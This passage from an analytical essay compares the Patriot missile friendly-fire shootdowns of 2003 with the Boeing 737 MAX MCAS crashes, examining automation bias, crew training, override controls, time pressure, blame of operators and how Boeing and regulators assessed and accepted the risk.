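The missile symbol also made it easy to count the same evidence twice. According to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the reasons for classifying the track as a missile. A crew that saw the symbol and then got no reply to an IFF query could mistake the silence for independent confirmation.

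The launch and impact points that made the false track of 2 April look credible also did not show that the track had been classified correctly, because a computer can project a path backwards and forwards from any track it has classified as ballistic.

The symbol also did not show that the classification might soon change. The RAF board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training favored firing early. Sources disagree about how practical a delay would have been. The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, while the Army Research Laboratory said they had less than 10 seconds.

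### Learning to trust the system

The Army's confidence in Patriot came largely from its use against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" about the system and grew complacent. He does not say how many Scuds Patriot stopped, which was still disputed long after the war, but the system's reputation influenced the Army whether or not it was deserved.

After the war, the Army staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less. But the crews needed to understand the system better than before, because they now supervised automation that handled routine cases by itself and required their help with unusual ones.

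The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but the RAF board found that the course concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognizing false alarms. If every alarm in an exercise represents a real missile, crews get good at shooting quickly but never practice deciding that a missile is not there. Commanders would also be unable to see this weakness in the crews' scores.

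The Army had the information it needed to design better exercises. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for considering human abilities when developing equipment.) Developers did not fully correct the errors in later software, and the Army did not cover them in crew training or operating procedures. Crews could therefore go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

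### The Army's assessment of its crews

Hawley's findings come from an assessment that Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas, requested after the war. Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and their "absolute trust in automation". In an email, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

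Researchers from the Army Research Laboratory spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 reading the documents of the boards of inquiry, interviewing people with relevant knowledge around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted them to explain how the air defense branch had got into a position where the shootdowns were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable", rather than reconstruct the events again.

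The researchers traced the problem to the designers, who had automated functions without working out what would be left for people to do or whether they could do it. The Army then failed to act on the known classification errors, trained crews through repetitive drills, and often assigned inexperienced soldiers to the most important consoles. By the time the war began, the crews were likely to accept the system's output. The Army's own board of inquiry reached a similar conclusion about training, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

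This was a case study with no comparison group of crews trained differently, so the researchers could not measure how much trust in the system had increased the risk of a mistaken launch. They also started from two known failures, and it is fairly easy to find a plausible chain of causes after a failure. But Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so at least part of his explanation does not depend on hindsight.

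A test in 2006 gives some further support. The Army had a unit of soldiers try new Patriot software that it had developed partly in response to the shootdowns. Simulated friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the researchers considered the unit's training inadequate, so the test could not separate the effects of the software from those of the training.

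The assessment describes both poor vigilance, where an operator fails to notice something, and biased decisions, where the operator notices it but accepts the machine's interpretation too readily. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol and acted on it promptly, so they seem to have been paying attention but wrongly trusted the display. Being more alert would not have helped them much if they still had no reason to doubt it.

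Some crews questioned the system. Soldiers in Kuwait had learned to distrust some of the false missiles on their displays, and Alpha Battery's officers checked the flight data before deciding not to fire on 2 April. Some of them had apparently learned this caution from experience with false alarms, not from their courses.

The main difficulty for the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes was that they did not know what they were trying to counteract. Automation bias is a poor explanation for the crashes. The Lion Air captain did not accept what MCAS was doing and trimmed against it more than 20 times. The Ethiopian captain's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot while his control column was shaking came closest to misplaced trust, but even they may have been a sensible way to reduce his workload.

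### Would more disclosure have been enough?

The Ethiopian crash is the best available test of whether better information would have saved the aircraft, because it happened four months after Boeing issued its bulletin. The cockpit recordings cannot show how well the two pilots knew the bulletin, but some of their actions matched its advice. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the crew cut power to the electric trim 38 seconds after the first MCAS command began. The crew of Lion Air 610, who had no bulletin, never cut power to the trim.

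The Ethiopian crew knew what was wrong but had no easy way to correct it, and they crashed. After they used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabilizer, it stayed nose-down, and the first officer could not move it by hand. The crew later restored the power, although Boeing had warned that the nose-down movements would continue unless crews used the switches. They may have forgotten the warning, or they may have remembered it and seen no other way to raise the nose.

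A fuller description might have helped earlier in the flight. The captain ordered the flaps up about a minute after his column began to shake, and MCAS could not act until they were up. If he had known this and realized that his AOA reading was false, he could have left the flaps extended. But he would have had to remember what he had read and make the connection within that minute, while dealing with the other warnings. Practice in a simulator would have given him a much better chance of doing so.

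The crew of the 28 October flight had no bulletin and no description of MCAS, yet they cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and their stabilizer was not stuck far nose-down at high speed. Better information would have improved the odds for all three crews, but its value depended on how soon they could use it.

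## How a crew could stop the action, and how long they had

To override an automatic action, a person has to recognize the fault, know the remedy, have time to use it, and be physically able and legally allowed to do so. Missing just one of these requirements can make the override useless. The pilots and the Patriot crews all had some way of stopping the automatic action, but they fell short on different requirements.

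### The controls in the cockpit

Pilots of the 737 MAX, as Boeing first delivered it, had four controls they could use against an unwanted MCAS command.

| Control | What it did | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raised the nose through the elevators | Did not stop the stabilizer |
| Electric trim switches | Stopped MCAS and reversed its movement | MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot let go |
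| Cutout switches | Cut power to the trim motor | Disabled the pilots' trim switches as well |
| Manual trim wheel | Moved the stabilizer without the motor | Slow, and very heavy at high speed |

When the nose drops, almost any pilot first pulls back on the control column. On earlier 737s this also stopped nose-down trim, but on the MAX, Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. In the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) on the Ethiopian crash, investigators used this change to identify MCAS activity in the recorder data, since only MCAS could move the stabilizer against a pilot's pull.

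The elevators could still hold the nose up, but only with great effort. In July 2019 the bureau put pilots in a MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa, with the trim and thrust set as they were when the Ethiopian crew cut the power. Two pilots pulling together got the nose 5 to 10 degrees above the horizon, but they considered the force unbearable for the time they had to hold it. They also tried and failed to return and land using only the elevators.

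The electric trim switches were the best of the four controls. They stopped MCAS at once, and MCAS could not act while a pilot was holding them. But Boeing had let MCAS move the stabilizer further nose-down than the switches could. With the flaps up, the switches could move it nose-down only to 3.85 units on the cockpit scale, while the first MCAS command on the Ethiopian flight moved it to 2.1.

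The cutout switches disconnected the motor from both automatic commands and the pilots' trim switches. The aircraft was fairly easy to fly if the crew trimmed back to neutral before cutting the power. A crew that cut the power too early was left with whatever setting MCAS had produced and could change it only with the trim wheel.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) notes that the FAA's emergency directive after the Lion Air crash instructed crews to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. This was good advice if the aircraft was already close to neutral trim, but if it was far out of trim, the instruction ruled out using the motor, the quickest way to correct the problem.

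### Why the wheel would not turn

Moving the stabilizer by one unit takes about 15 turns of the trim wheel. The force needed to turn the wheel depends on the aircraft's speed and how far it is out of trim.

When the stabilizer is too far nose-down, pilots hold the nose up by pulling the column, which tilts up the elevators at the rear of the stabilizer. The air then pushes down on the elevators and tends to force the stabilizer's front edge up, which is the nose-down direction. To correct the trim, a pilot has to turn the trim wheel by hand to bring the front edge down against this load. The further the aircraft is out of trim, the harder the crew must pull on the column, which makes the wheel harder to turn. Air loads also grow with the square of the speed, so they are about 2.4 times as large at 340 knots as at 220.

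In December 2019 investigators from Ethiopia, France and the United States, together with Boeing staff, measured the force on a flight-control test rig in Seattle.

| Simulated condition | Force on the wheel | What the testers noted |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | Harder, but possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky, and enough of a strain to affect speech |
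| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30–40 lb | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The rig could not simulate an aircraft more than 1.5 units out of trim, but the Ethiopian aircraft was about 2.5 units out when the first officer tried the wheel. Boeing calculated that he needed between 42 and 53 pounds of force. The rig's results fit this range. At 340 knots, being 1.5 units out of trim added about 14 pounds, and if the force kept rising at that rate, 2.5 units would require a total of about 44 pounds.

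The first officer would have had to turn the wheel about 40 times. The recordings indicate that he stopped pulling on the column, tried the wheel for about five seconds and said it was not working. Meanwhile, the captain was holding the nose up by himself.

The tests in Addis Ababa covered more of the relevant conditions but were less precise, because the pilots only graded how hard the wheel was to turn. With the trim at 2.5 units, pilots could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not move it at 250 or 300, even when both tried together.

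The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations* quotes training material for the 737-200 that addressed this problem in the early 1980s. It recommended a "roller coaster" technique if other methods failed. The pilots relax their pull and let the nose drop, which takes some of the load off the stabilizer, then wind the wheel while it is easier to turn. They pull the nose up again and repeat until the aircraft is in trim. The current manual said only that it might be necessary to relieve the air loads "aerodynamically", without describing the maneuver.

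This technique requires height, and the Ethiopian aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew cut the power. The crew would also have had to let the nose drop deliberately while putting all their effort into holding it up. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* points out that when Boeing recommended the cutout switches after the Lion Air crash, it gave no indication that a crew might be unable to move the wheel.

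Using the motor again would have been more promising than turning the trim wheel by hand. At the pilots' trim rate, 12.5 seconds of electric trim would have moved the stabilizer 2.5 units, as far as the 40 turns of the wheel. When the crew restored the power, their two brief inputs moved the stabilizer, so the motor still worked at that speed. If they had held the switch much longer and then cut the power within five seconds of releasing it, they might have recovered. But they would have had to work this out themselves, against the directive and with little time left.

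### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to act

Boeing told the NTSB that its safety assessment of MCAS assumed pilots would readily recognize an unwanted command and could counter it with ordinary control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would then take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column, by retrimming or changing the aircraft's configuration, and follow memorized procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, which treated high control forces after a failure as too brief to matter.

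The certification test for an out-of-trim aircraft used three seconds of trim movement, which gives some idea of the timescale regulators meant by "immediate", though the word does not specify an exact time. All three crews took longer than three seconds.

| Flight | First nose-up trim after MCAS started | Share of the first command it reversed | Power to the motor cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October | After a 10-second command | – | After several commands |
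| Lion Air 610 | After about 10 seconds | 0.9 of 2.3 units | Never |
| Ethiopian 302 | After about 14 seconds | 0.3 of 2.5 units | After 38 seconds |

Ten to fourteen seconds is not especially slow for pilots dealing with a shaking column and conflicting instruments. The size of the correction mattered at least as much as the delay. Boeing's assessment implied that pilots would keep trimming until the force on the column was gone, but the Ethiopian captain trimmed for two seconds and went on pulling. The Lion Air 610 captain soon learned to reverse almost all of MCAS's trim, but he never went on to cut power to the trim motor.

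According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, Boeing's simulator tests left out the other effects of a failed sensor, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a "gap" between the assumptions and what the crews experienced.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to require Boeing to reexamine every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts a failure could set off. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The second extended this to all other airliners certified in the United States, and the third asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

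The next two recommendations were that the FAA develop methods for checking how pilots really respond to failures, and then write them into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had concluded in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory", so regulators had known about this weakness for 17 years. The last two were that the FAA develop a design standard for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts appear together, and later require aircraft to have them.

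The NTSB wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond, as they would test a valve or a sensor. It did not object to relying on pilots as a safeguard.

### How long a Patriot crew had

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide about the Tornado. The Army Research Laboratory put the time at less than ten seconds. General Vane was describing the nature of the job, not timing an engagement, when he spoke of "one minute of panic," so his phrase does not support the ministry's figure.

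The two estimates might both be right if they start from different moments. Suppose, for example, that a missile flies straight at a battery at one kilometer per second and the radar first detects it 60 kilometers away. It will arrive in one minute. If the crew wants to hit it 10 kilometers out and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, the crew must fire within 35 seconds of detection. The software uses some of that time to form and classify the track, and the IFF query and any call to headquarters use more. The crew could well have less than ten seconds left to think about the result.

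These figures are illustrative, and the real ones depend on the threat. The crew had to know what the object was before they could know how much time they had. They could wait as long as they liked if it was an aircraft, but they could lose their radar by waiting if it was an anti-radiation missile.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado without anyone having to overrule it. An anti-radiation missile keeps heading for the radar. A jet returning to base may look similar when it starts its descent, which is when the Tornado met the criteria for a missile, but it has to slow down, level off and turn towards the runway before landing. As the Tornado's path changed, it would have stopped matching a missile's profile.

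The Patriot crew therefore needed only to hold fire for a while. The rules of engagement permitted self-defense but are not known to have required the crew to shoot. The crew possibly had time to wait, but their training gave them little reason to think that waiting would help.

On 2 April the crew of Echo Battery had less opportunity to stop the launch, because the order to bring the launchers to ready was enough to set it off. A person could intervene only once it had started.

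### Aborting a missile in flight

Hawley lists an in-flight abort, available in both modes, as the last step in Patriot's decision cycle. This is valuable in principle because the crew can fire in time to stop a real missile and keep checking the track while the interceptor is on its way.

Lieutenant White had less than ten seconds to evade the interceptors, so the people on the ground probably had little longer to abort them. In that time, the tactical director at battalion headquarters would have had to notice that his order had caused a launch, realize that the track was false, and get the interceptors stopped. If Hawley is right that the director meant the order only as preparation, he may have spent some of those seconds working out why missiles had launched.

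Wrongly aborting could also have been disastrous, because chemical attacks were expected near Karbala and a real missile might have killed many people. If there was no missile, aborting would have wasted two interceptors.

An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general for failing to terminate the engagement. The board found that there had been enough evidence at the time to stop it after the launch. Hawley called this "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. He thought that the crews in both shootdowns had done what their training and commanders encouraged them to do. He also doubted that those who fired on the F/A-18 knew for certain that they had engaged it.

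His objection is convincing as far as the abort is concerned. The board knew that the track was false, which made the signs much easier to find than they would be for an officer who had just heard two batteries report a missile. But the board had a point if it meant that a glance at the track's speed would have exposed the mistake, because officers at Alpha Battery avoided a launch by checking their flight data. That check would have shown nothing wrong if interference had given the false track a convincing speed.

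The reprimand also concerned an odd part of the director's conduct. His order to bring the launchers to ready had greater consequences, and an officer in his position should have known which mode his batteries were in. Hawley's defense is weaker on that point, although such a mistake is easy to make in a system where a single forgotten setting turns preparation into a launch.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

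The Ethiopian bureau named MCAS as the only probable cause of the crash of Flight 302. The French accident investigation agency, BEA (2023), agreed with its analysis of MCAS but thought the bureau had neglected the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first acted. The NTSB went further and wrote, in comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, that correct handling under the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane".

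According to the French BEA, the crew should have responded to the shaking column by holding it firmly, switching off the autopilot and the automatic throttle, and lowering the nose. They lowered the nose but did not take the other steps, and the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot, first at about 350 feet, below the airline's minimum of 500. The message that the airspeeds disagreed called for another checklist. With the flaps extended, it required the crew to raise the nose to 10 degrees and set the engine fans to 80 percent. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* gives the flight's thrust setting as 94 percent, which the crew never reduced.

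Once MCAS had acted, the captain pulled with 100 to 125 pounds of force but used the electric trim for just two seconds. In Boeing's engineering simulator, crews felt it was instinctive to keep trimming until the force was gone. Those crews knew the session was about MCAS, so their experience shows that the remedy was natural and available, but not how reliably a surprised crew would use it.

The Ethiopian side could answer that the same false reading kept the thrust high. FlightGlobal reports that the inquiry found the bad data prevented the flight management computer from detecting the altitude at which it should have reduced thrust automatically. The pilots could still have pulled the thrust levers back themselves, and they had a reason to when an overspeed warning later sounded. But the engines hang below the wings, so cutting thrust would at first have tended to lower the nose further.

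Lower speed would also have been less help in turning the trim wheel than the French comments suggest. Pilots in the Addis Ababa simulator could barely move it at 220 knots with the trim at 2.5 units. Less thrust would have reduced the force on the column and given the crew more time, which might have been enough. But the crew's failure to trim fully before cutting electric power to the trim seems to have been the more important error.

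Some accounts make the crew's position look more hopeless than it was. The Independent reported that the pilots had followed the prescribed procedure and still could not save the aircraft, which is fair up to the moment they restored power to the trim motor. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* states that the crew eventually could not oppose MCAS with either the column or the electric trim. The recorder data supports this for the column, but the trim switches moved the stabilizer whenever the motor had power.

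The parties also disagreed about who should have prepared the pilots. The airline had distributed the MCAS information through Logipad, an electronic system, and the BEA objected that this gave the airline no way to check whether crews had read and understood the material. The Ethiopian list of contributing factors, reproduced by AeroInside, instead includes Boeing's omission of MCAS from training and its failure to answer the airline's safety questions. Answers might have cleared up confusion about what to do first. Regulators were also partly responsible, since they had ordered airlines to pass on instructions but had not required formal training.

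Both the Ethiopians and the Americans had a stake in the outcome. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* notes that the Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft. The BEA's position is the most persuasive of the three because the agency accepts that MCAS was a major cause and still asks why the crew didn't use effective controls. A manufacturer can be at fault for causing an emergency even if the crew made mistakes that a better-prepared crew would have avoided.

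The NTSB could criticize Boeing's assumptions in 2019 and the crew's actions three years later without contradicting itself. Whether a particular crew could have recovered is a separate question from whether a designer may rely on every crew to do so.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though that person had little control over what the system did. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France 447, which the NTSB compared with the MAX accidents because its crew faced a confusing succession of failure messages.

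Of the MAX crews, Lion Air 610's comes closest to her description. Nobody had told its pilots about MCAS, and any criticism of them for not cutting power to the electric trim has to allow for that. The Ethiopian crew knew more and had more control, so criticism of their trimming is not simply misplaced. Blaming the pilots did not shield Boeing in the official findings, since even the BEA, which criticized them, accepted the case against MCAS.

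The idea applies better to Boeing's safety assessment from before the accidents. Boeing had counted on pilots to counter an MCAS failure by pulling back on the control column, trimming, and cutting power to the trim motor. If they failed, they could look like the cause of the crash.

In the Patriot cases, blame did not always fall on the operator. After the loss of the Tornado, US Central Command cleared the battery's crew of negligence. Others blamed the dead airmen for leaving their IFF off, a claim the RAF board rejected. The airmen were easy to blame but had no control over Patriot, so Elish's idea must be broadened to include them.

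The tactical director fits it much better. The board wanted to reprimand him for missing a last chance, only seconds long, to stop an engagement that the software had set up and his order had perhaps unintentionally released. The board also criticized the Army's training, but he was the individual it proposed to punish. The designers and commanders who had left him so little time were less directly involved in the launch.

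Hawley describes how an organization can create such a position without meaning to. US policy required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot but never clearly defined it, and in his experience officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough. The person at that station has the legal power to stop the system and will be answerable if it goes wrong, whether or not the organization has given them the knowledge and time to use that power.

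## Why the risk was accepted beforehand

Boeing and the Army knew their systems could trigger falsely. Boeing listed an unwanted MCAS command among the hazards of the 737 MAX and had pilots respond to one in a simulator. The Army had seen Patriot misclassify tracks in its own tests. Both went ahead because they thought the danger was small and expected pilots and Patriot crews to handle a false trigger.

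### How severity sets the requirements

The manufacturer of a new airliner has to work out how each system might fail and how severe the result would be. It puts each failure into a severity class, and the class limits how often the failure may occur. The table gives the limits that engineers conventionally use for airliners.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin that the crew can easily handle | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
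| Major | Less control or redundancy, or noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious injuries or some deaths possible | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Under a second rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable that failure is. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes this rule from an FAA circular for small aircraft, but the same principle applies to airliners.

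Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major". Suppose, for illustration, that an AOA sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. An MCAS that relies on one sensor would then fail at half the rate allowed for a major failure, but at 50 times the rate allowed for a hazardous one. If the failure were catastrophic, the single-fault rule would prohibit the design at any failure rate.

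If MCAS acted only when both sensors read high, a false trigger would require both to fail in the same hour. At the same assumed failure rate, this would happen once in 40 billion hours, which is rare enough for every severity class. The calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but a flock of birds could damage both sensors, or a workshop could make the same mistake on both. Still, the severity class largely decided whether Boeing needed the second sensor.

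Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker based on the 767 airliner. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two AOA sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and with limited power, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

Boeing also had reason to expect sensor failures. The committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged AOA sensors on US aircraft. It also cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of AOA sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Without the hours flown, these counts don't give a failure rate, but they show that faulty AOA sensors were not unusual.

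### How Boeing arrived at "major"

In the simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. It therefore did not simulate a failed sensor or the alerts that such a failure would set off.

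Boeing justified the "major" rating to the NTSB partly by arguing that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. This argument did not fit MCAS well, because the system moved the stabilizer in short bursts.

The rating also depended heavily on how quickly pilots responded. In an internal document from July 2015, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, Boeing put the typical reaction time at about four seconds and described a reaction slower than ten seconds as "catastrophic", because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. A few more seconds of delay therefore moved the same failure up two classes, where the acceptable rate is 10,000 times lower.

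Boeing recorded this result when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, so the danger existed before Boeing raised that limit. Boeing updated the document six times by 2018 and kept the result in it, but the committee found no evidence that the company ever told the FAA about the result.

After one slow reaction in a simulator, Boeing should have found out how often airline pilots would be that slow, which a single case could not show. If even one pilot in a thousand took more than ten seconds, a sensor failure every 200,000 hours would cause a catastrophe every 200 million hours, five times the permitted rate. To justify the "major" rating, Boeing needed evidence that slow reactions were extremely rare, and a few sessions with its own test pilots could not provide that.

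### Questions from Boeing's own engineers

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the software did some checking, but MCAS continued to rely on a single sensor. The engineer also carried out certification work on the FAA's behalf as an authorized representative.

The issue came up again the following June, a few months after Boeing expanded MCAS. During a low-speed maneuver, a test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. The engineer who had asked about the sensor noticed in the flight data that the repeated commands were making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended a closer look. The test pilot filed a formal problem report, which Boeing calls a squawk.

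Another engineer asked what would happen if the AOA reading was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This was presumably true of a reading the computers recognized as invalid, but not of a wrong reading that looked normal, like those on both flights that later crashed. Someone else asked whether the repeated commands were a safety issue. The reply was that they were not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as happened at the end of Lion Air 610.

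Boeing held a meeting on 22 June 2016 to settle these questions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the minutes, which describe raising the AOA at which MCAS activates as an easy fix for the test pilot's complaint. The participants concluded that other systems, such as the column shaker, would also react to false AOA readings and that MCAS was "small in comparison", so they saw no need for a redesign. They planned no further flight tests.

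The participants correctly expected a bad sensor to set off several other systems. They took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but it should have made them worry more, because the other alerts would make the trim problem harder for pilots to recognize.

Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. That account of the decision is fair, but Boeing had not tested whether airline crews could do this with a failed sensor.

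### An assessment of the smaller MCAS

In March 2016, Boeing quadrupled the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer and let it act in ordinary slow flight. The FAA (2022) listed the extent of this authority as a separate safety issue. Boeing had pilots try the enlarged function in a motion simulator and concluded that the hazard was still "major", according to the NTSB. But Boeing did not update the rest of its safety analysis.

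Boeing acknowledged the gaps in a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash.

| Issue | What Boeing had done about it |
|---|---|
| Wrong data from one AOA sensor | Identified it but did not analyze it, on engineering judgment |
| Repeated unwanted MCAS commands | Judged them no worse than a single command |
| One sensor lost, then wrong data from the other | Accepted it as extremely improbable without a simulator test |
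| The enlargement of MCAS | Did not repeat the failure analysis or update the limits in the hazard table |

The second judgment is correct only if the pilots fully reverse each command before the next one begins. A simulator session with a false sensor reading and a distracted crew would probably have shown that the pilots might not do this.

Boeing nevertheless concluded that none of these gaps broke any rule. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA also found no violations. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, said in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020) that the FAA had followed its certification process but that it and Boeing now had to reevaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report were much harsher about Boeing and the FAA,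 but they too thought the system needed repair, because such an aircraft had complied with its rules.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice that the assessment was out of date. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated this too in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft in March. Its staff wrote 88 issue papers on aspects of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was about MCAS.

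Boeing had chosen to describe MCAS in a way that made such attention less likely. In June 2013 its employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim System, because there "may be greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized that it was new. Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the enlarged operating range and that FAA staff had observed the function in test flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the change. But the certification plans did not, so an FAA engineer who relied on them would have assessed MCAS with its original, smaller operating range.

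Boeing's statements to the FAA's evaluators also led to a criminal case. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the FAA over the agency's evaluation of the MAX, but agreed to defer prosecution if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and met compliance obligations for three years. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in 2024, the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance and ethics program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal. Under a non-prosecution agreement of May 2025, Boeing avoided a conviction, paid a further $444.5 million to victims' families and committed about $455 million to compliance and safety, though some of the families objected. In August 2026, Hindustan Times (2026) described the case as finally resolved, with Boeing still required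 to keep an independent compliance consultant and cooperate with the authorities for two years from the agreement.

### The FAA's estimate after Lion Air

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged. Its analysis, completed on 3 December 2018, used a standard method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The FAA assumed that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS command.

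The estimate was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years if nobody corrected MCAS, or about one crash every two years across an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It already allowed for the emergency directive with instructions for pilots. The FAA's review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, expected by July 2019.

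The estimate also shows how much depended on the "major" rating. If one false activation in a hundred causes a crash, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 432 million hours in 30 years, with one false activation every 288,000 hours. That rate is well within the limit for a major failure, so the fleet could have 15 crashes even if MCAS met the requirement Boeing had set for it.

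On the FAA's assumptions, the risk over the next few months was much smaller than the prediction of 15 crashes suggests. About 250 MAX aircraft were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, and 387 by the time of the Ethiopian one. If an average of 400 were in service until July 2019, a twelfth of the planned fleet, the estimate implied one crash every 24 years. The chance of a crash in the seven months until the expected repair was about 2.4 percent. An official could have thought this risk acceptable for a short time and let the aircraft keep flying, though it is high by the standards of airline travel.

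The weakest part of the estimate was the assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to handle a false MCAS activation. When the FAA made the estimate, two crews were known to have faced one, and one of them had crashed. If the true failure rate was 1 percent, the chance of seeing a crash in two such flights was about one in 50. Two flights are very little evidence, and flights that ended safely are easier to miss. The new directive should also have improved the odds. But the FAA had no comparable evidence for its more optimistic figure.

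If one crew in a hundred fails to recover, the calculation gives a 2.4 percent chance of a crash before the repair. If half of all crews fail, it gives about 1.2 expected crashes. The Ethiopian crash came three months after the review board saw the estimate. It makes a failure rate of one in a hundred hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the true rate was one in two.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended relying on pilots in an interview with committee staff. "Pilots are part of the system," he said, "and we rely on the pilots to do certain things." He said he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. In February 2019 he and other officials had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

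FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson told a hearing in December 2019 that the agency had not really known the root cause of the crash when it made its decision, but he later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The FAA also refused to say which senior officials knew about the estimate, so it is unclear whether the people who could have grounded the aircraft had seen it. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after every other aviation authority had done so.

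The Department of Transportation's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes key safety decisions, such as groundings, and revise the TARAM handbook. The FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

### What the Army had been told

The Army and its allies had seen IFF fail in many training exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4's poor performance in Iraq was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that Phil Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Defense Department, suggested that officials did not consider IFF as important as expensive, highly visible programs. An IFF set is also useful only if many aircraft and batteries have working equipment and the right codes, so no single program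 manager could solve the problem.

The Army took the close calls reported from the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that Patriot was safe, because they had not ended in accidents, though they could also have been read as warnings. The reports were anecdotal, so officers who wanted to limit automatic mode had only weak evidence to weigh against Patriot's apparent success.

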